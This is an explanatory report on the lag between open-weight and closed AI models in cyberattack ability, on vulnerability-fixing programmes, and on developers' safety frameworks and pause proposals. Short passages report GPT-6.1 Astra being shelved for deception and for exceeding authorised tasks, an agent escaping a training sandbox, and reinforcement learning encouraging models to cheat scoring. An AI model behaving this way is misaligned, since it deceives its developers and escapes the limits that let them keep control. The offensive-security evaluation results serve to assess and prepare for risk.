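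At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

The study also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity.

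AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The number of steps a model completes also does not show whether it stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. Difficulty with long plans would fit the coding tests, where open-weight models fell further behind as the work got harder. The simulated network has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off security alerts. AISI also did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

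The open-weight models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

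For the price of one network run with Opus 4.5, a user could make about 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the extra attempts help only with tasks the cheaper model can sometimes solve. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

### Other estimates of the lag

CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6. A research summary reposted by 4o4 AI describes another study, in which ten security professionals helped to estimate how long 291 tasks take. That study estimated that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and estimated its lag at six to seven months.

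| Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | just over 4 months |
| 4o4 AI's summary | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates cover different models and tests, so the longer lag for GLM-5.3 does not prove that the gap widened after June. When Epoch AI introduced the index, it combined about 15 benchmarks, including ExploitBench and the simulated networks, where open-weight models trail by more than on short tasks.

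The sources also disagree on whether open-weight models are further behind in security than in other work. CAISI puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind in overall capability, which is longer than its lag in security. Epoch AI's figures show the opposite, with an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026.

The lags AISI measured cover only closed models that came before a large jump in capability. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in April with some of the largest gains AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those gains as quickly.

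### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the level of Mythos Preview

GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's partners received a stronger version. Epoch AI estimates that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

GLM-5.2 was far below this level, and Kimi K3 came only somewhat closer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The US models' average ExploitBench score comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

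| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to the most serious level, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network runs, out of 10 | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was also well below Mythos Preview, which had scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test two weeks earlier. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less from them. Kimi K3 completed the whole network once, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A lag based on the first completion would therefore look short, but Kimi K3's average run ended around the halfway point.

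The security company Irregular later ran the published weights on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the first verified success by an open-weight model on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview's score as 29.2%. On FrontierCyber, which requires new research on real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified success. These tests did not cover K3.1 Pro, which has reduced abilities.

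The case for a match is stronger for GLM-5.3. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeats his view that the model crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". He also describes how Epoch AI's staff used it to build a working Firefox exploit, but notes that an exploit is only one part of an attack.

Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag gives this view less support. That long before GLM-5.3's release in late summer, the best closed models were older than Mythos Preview. Counting back from October instead gives a date near Mythos Preview's announcement. GLM-5.3 may therefore have come close, but the evidence does not establish that any open-weight model has matched the version Anthropic's partners used in April.

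Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built so far.

### How defenders used the time

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Their progress depends on fixing flaws as well as finding them, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install the patch.

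In a hypothetical example, defenders get access to a closed model on 1 April, and an equally capable open-weight model appears 150 days later, on 29 August. Each flaw the closed model finds takes 60 days for a person to verify and report, 14 days to patch, and another 45 days for users to install the patch. That adds up to 119 days, so defenders must find a flaw by 2 May to fix it before the open-weight model appears. A model that finds flaws twice as fast would not change this deadline. If people verified and reported each flaw in 10 days instead of 60, the deadline would move to 21 June.

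Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing. The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

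The model's capability does not fully explain these discoveries. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

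Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Openwall (2026) quotes the company's public count for May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives most of the September figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
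| Repaired | 97 | 202 or 421 |
| Reported and still open | about 1,500 | about 1,900 to 2,100 |

Anthropic's list of individual flaws showed 202 repairs in September, while its summary page gave 421. The number of open reports grew on either count. In May, Anthropic had attributed the low number of repairs partly to the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw is made public. By September, that period had ended for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 repairs were to those flaws, about three quarters of the group remained unrepaired, though Anthropic had withdrawn some of its reports.

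The main shortage was people's time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not write patches fast enough. Outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as serious. Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, similarly found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws in the September list as high or critical, whereas maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

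Well-staffed companies kept up with repairs much better than the open-source projects that many of them depend on. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws through Anthropic's security product. Because they were fixing their own code, they did not have to wait for volunteers or formally report the flaws to another project.

Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. Over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little evidence of new harm. A wave of critical disclosures, known as "Black October", followed in late October. He still largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and he expects a costly change in how the industry handles software.

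A quiet month in autumn is weak evidence about April, because by autumn defenders had spent about five months finding and fixing flaws. The October disclosures are also inconclusive, because defenders may have found some of the disclosed flaws first, and nobody has shown how many of the disclosures or reported hacks involved an open-weight model.

### Benefits for defenders and researchers

Open-weight models can also help with the repairs. A bank or hospital can run one on its own machines and search its code for flaws without sending it to another company. It can adapt the model to its own systems, it pays only for computing, and the developer can't change or retire its copy. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cisco has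 published open-weight models made to find vulnerabilities.

Some safety research, including part of AISI's work on model transparency, requires access to a model's weights. Public weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's help. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Before Kimi K3's weights were public, UK AISI and CAISI could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

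Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because a ransomware group, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week. The Glasswing figures support Papadatos on the speed of repair. They also suggest that cheap open-weight models could help most by checking reports and drafting patches for understaffed projects. For that, maintainers would need models that judge severity more accurately than Claude did.

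## Safety commitments when competitors are close behind

Defenders get preparation time only if the first developer to reach a capability restricts it or delays its release. That developer loses sales by holding back, and its restraint protects fewer people once a rival offers the same capability without restrictions. Most leading developers publish safety frameworks, voluntary policies that set out which dangers they test for and which safeguards they require. Several include rules for cases where a rival takes less care.

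### Anthropic ends its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and required stricter safeguards at each one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before it reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

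Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. An appendix contains the promises that remain, and each depends on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
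| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise of delay applies in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards. The first depends on clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead, which it will seldom have, given that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The second does not apply if even one competitor has weak safeguards.

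When competitors are close behind, Anthropic's policy relies on disclosure. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the decision.

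Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy calls a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. A doubling in the speed of Anthropic's research because of AI could therefore bring the promises of delay into force, but Anthropic said in August that this had not yet happened. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but this does not establish whether AI had doubled the speed of research, because METR compared them with a later period and included causes other than AI. Anthropic has since revised the policy and lists version 3.3, of 26 May, as the latest.

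### Competition and Anthropic's other reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that one developer's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

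Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply to a company with no rivals. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before it ended. The highest safety levels might require protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible". A promise to pause until that protection existed could have meant an indefinite halt.

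Anthropic's experience with the lower levels was better. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, on its own and at what it calls reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. Competitors can therefore copy safety practices as well as capabilities, at least when the practices are inexpensive.

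### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's public share offering, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

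The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Constantin (2026) confirms in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that CAIS's complaint about weakened pledges refers to the February change.

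The pledge did become weaker, but "quietly" is a poor description, since Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and published a list of revisions. The statement's introduction acknowledges that the charge of racing also applies to Anthropic's rivals, but the statement specifically criticizes Anthropic for profiting from a reputation for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

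The change may also have made other companies' promises less credible. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages further loosening.

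### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements for a type of danger if a rival releases a system that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

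If a rival publishes an equally capable model with no filters, attackers whom OpenAI blocks can switch to it. OpenAI's filters would then prevent little harm, even if they stopped 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and they would still obstruct legitimate users. Relaxing them is reasonable in that case. If the rival's model is weaker, however, the filters still stop attackers who need the stronger one.

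Whether two models are equally capable can depend on the test. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short security tasks but stalled in the simulated network. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could cite the first result. OpenAI's last condition requires it to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but the more careless the rival is, the further OpenAI may relax them.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was less specific. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and said that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, a model reached the critical level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already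 enabled the same scenario, Meta's model might not count as critical. Of the three companies, only OpenAI listed conditions that it had to meet before relaxing a safeguard.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI nevertheless held back a model in a close race. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after planning an October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety lead, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

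OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after a planned date sometime in October. This was 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, compared with the average of 51 days between releases that Cloutier and colleagues calculated for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra. The financial cost to OpenAI is unknown, but it lost a few weeks, which is longer than some of the leads the two companies have held over each other.

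In a separate decision that month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company's claim that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which OpenAI did not quantify.

These decisions show that a developer can hold back a flawed model without falling far behind. They required little restraint, though, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. It is harder to withhold a model that works well for customers but would also help attackers. The model released after the wait also wasn't clearly safer than the one already on sale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra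 on most alignment tests.

Companies also compete over how much their safeguards get in users' way. In early September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). More accurate filters could explain the reductions without any loss of protection, but the figures alone don't show whether they do. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic, he said both cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

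### What the followers publish

Safety frameworks are less common among the followers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published one, including Amazon and xAI but not Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A framework does not guarantee good practice. xAI has one, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave it a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh in the index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

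Some companies without a framework have still taken precautions. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since neither company was following a published rule, outsiders cannot predict whether either will do the same next time. Government testing partly makes up for this, as when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argues that businesses that download a model can add the controls they need, and that leaving such decisions to a handful of companies is itself a risk. This is fair for business users, but a criminal who downloads the same model will not add controls.

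Laws have begun to require safety frameworks, but they may not cover developers that follow close behind the leaders. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that figure, so a developer that learns the leaders' methods could build a comparable model without exceeding the threshold.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

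On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but each would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit.

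A model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token. If a text has two tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 80% and 20%, the geometric mean is 40% (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2). The perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 2.5. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.5 tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Better models have lower perplexity and loss.

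Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has used its own unpublished code to test this. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

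Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The largest is that it misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Japanese site oaoage reproduces his comparison of loss with AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

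| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. It would also not have covered much of the followers' progress. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 more post-training, so the limit would barely distinguish between them.

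Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change its loss by adjusting the training data or the test format. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can encourage models to cheat the scoring program. He adds that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast losses fall but not the losses themselves.

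These objections are strong against using loss alone, but Kaplan himself says Pachocki wants limits based on "loss and other measurements". Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research, and he suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Loss is precise but leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Kaplan's combination would measure the dangers more directly, but its results would be open to dispute and harder to turn into a clear limit. Anthropic gave up its own thresholds partly because it could not tell whether models had crossed them.

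### How much time a pause can gain

In an invented example, developer A is one month ahead of B and six months ahead of C, and all three advance at the same speed. If A pauses for a year, B reaches A's level after one month and moves past it, so the pause delays the frontier by one month. If A and B both pause, the delay is six months, or longer if C had been learning from them.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's jumps within two to four weeks, so a long pause by either company alone would gain little time. If the closed developers had paused together in early December, they could have gained about three months, based on Raschka's figure for how far open-weight models lag. The gain would probably have been larger on the difficult coding and security tasks where open models are further behind.

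A long pause by one company is largely pointless when competitors are close behind, but other kinds of restraint are still worthwhile. A developer that filters dangerous requests, or restricts access as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can keep training stronger models while defenders prepare.

The case for shared rules is that a developer that takes precautions alone may lose ground to competitors. Anthropic called for the option of a collective slowdown in June, four months after it dropped its own promise to pause. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. In November he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI-driven research. He also argued that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions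 and has other ways to hold China back. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. This is a reason to have someone outside the industry enforce the rules, as Amodei's law would at least partly do.

Gan's model of a pause between two countries suggests that close competition also makes an agreement harder to keep. Each country can secretly resume development, and the other needs time to notice and respond. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance takes less time the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

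| Change to Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it cannot begin |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the model covers two countries rather than a dozen companies. More participants would probably make an agreement harder to reach and to check. At least five open-weight developers had reached the level of Opus 4.5 by December.

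Gan also finds that some national rules can increase worldwide risk if the other country keeps racing. For example, a rule that slows the leader late in development may let the follower catch up when the models are most dangerous. This supports including followers in an agreement, though not abandoning rules altogether.

Monitoring also requires companies to reveal information that rivals could use, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. Anthropic's February policy offers one way around this problem. When a risk report requires outside review, the reviewers see a version with only legally necessary redactions and publish their verdict without the confidential details. Developers could monitor a shared limit the same way if each of them, including the followers, admitted reviewers the others trusted.
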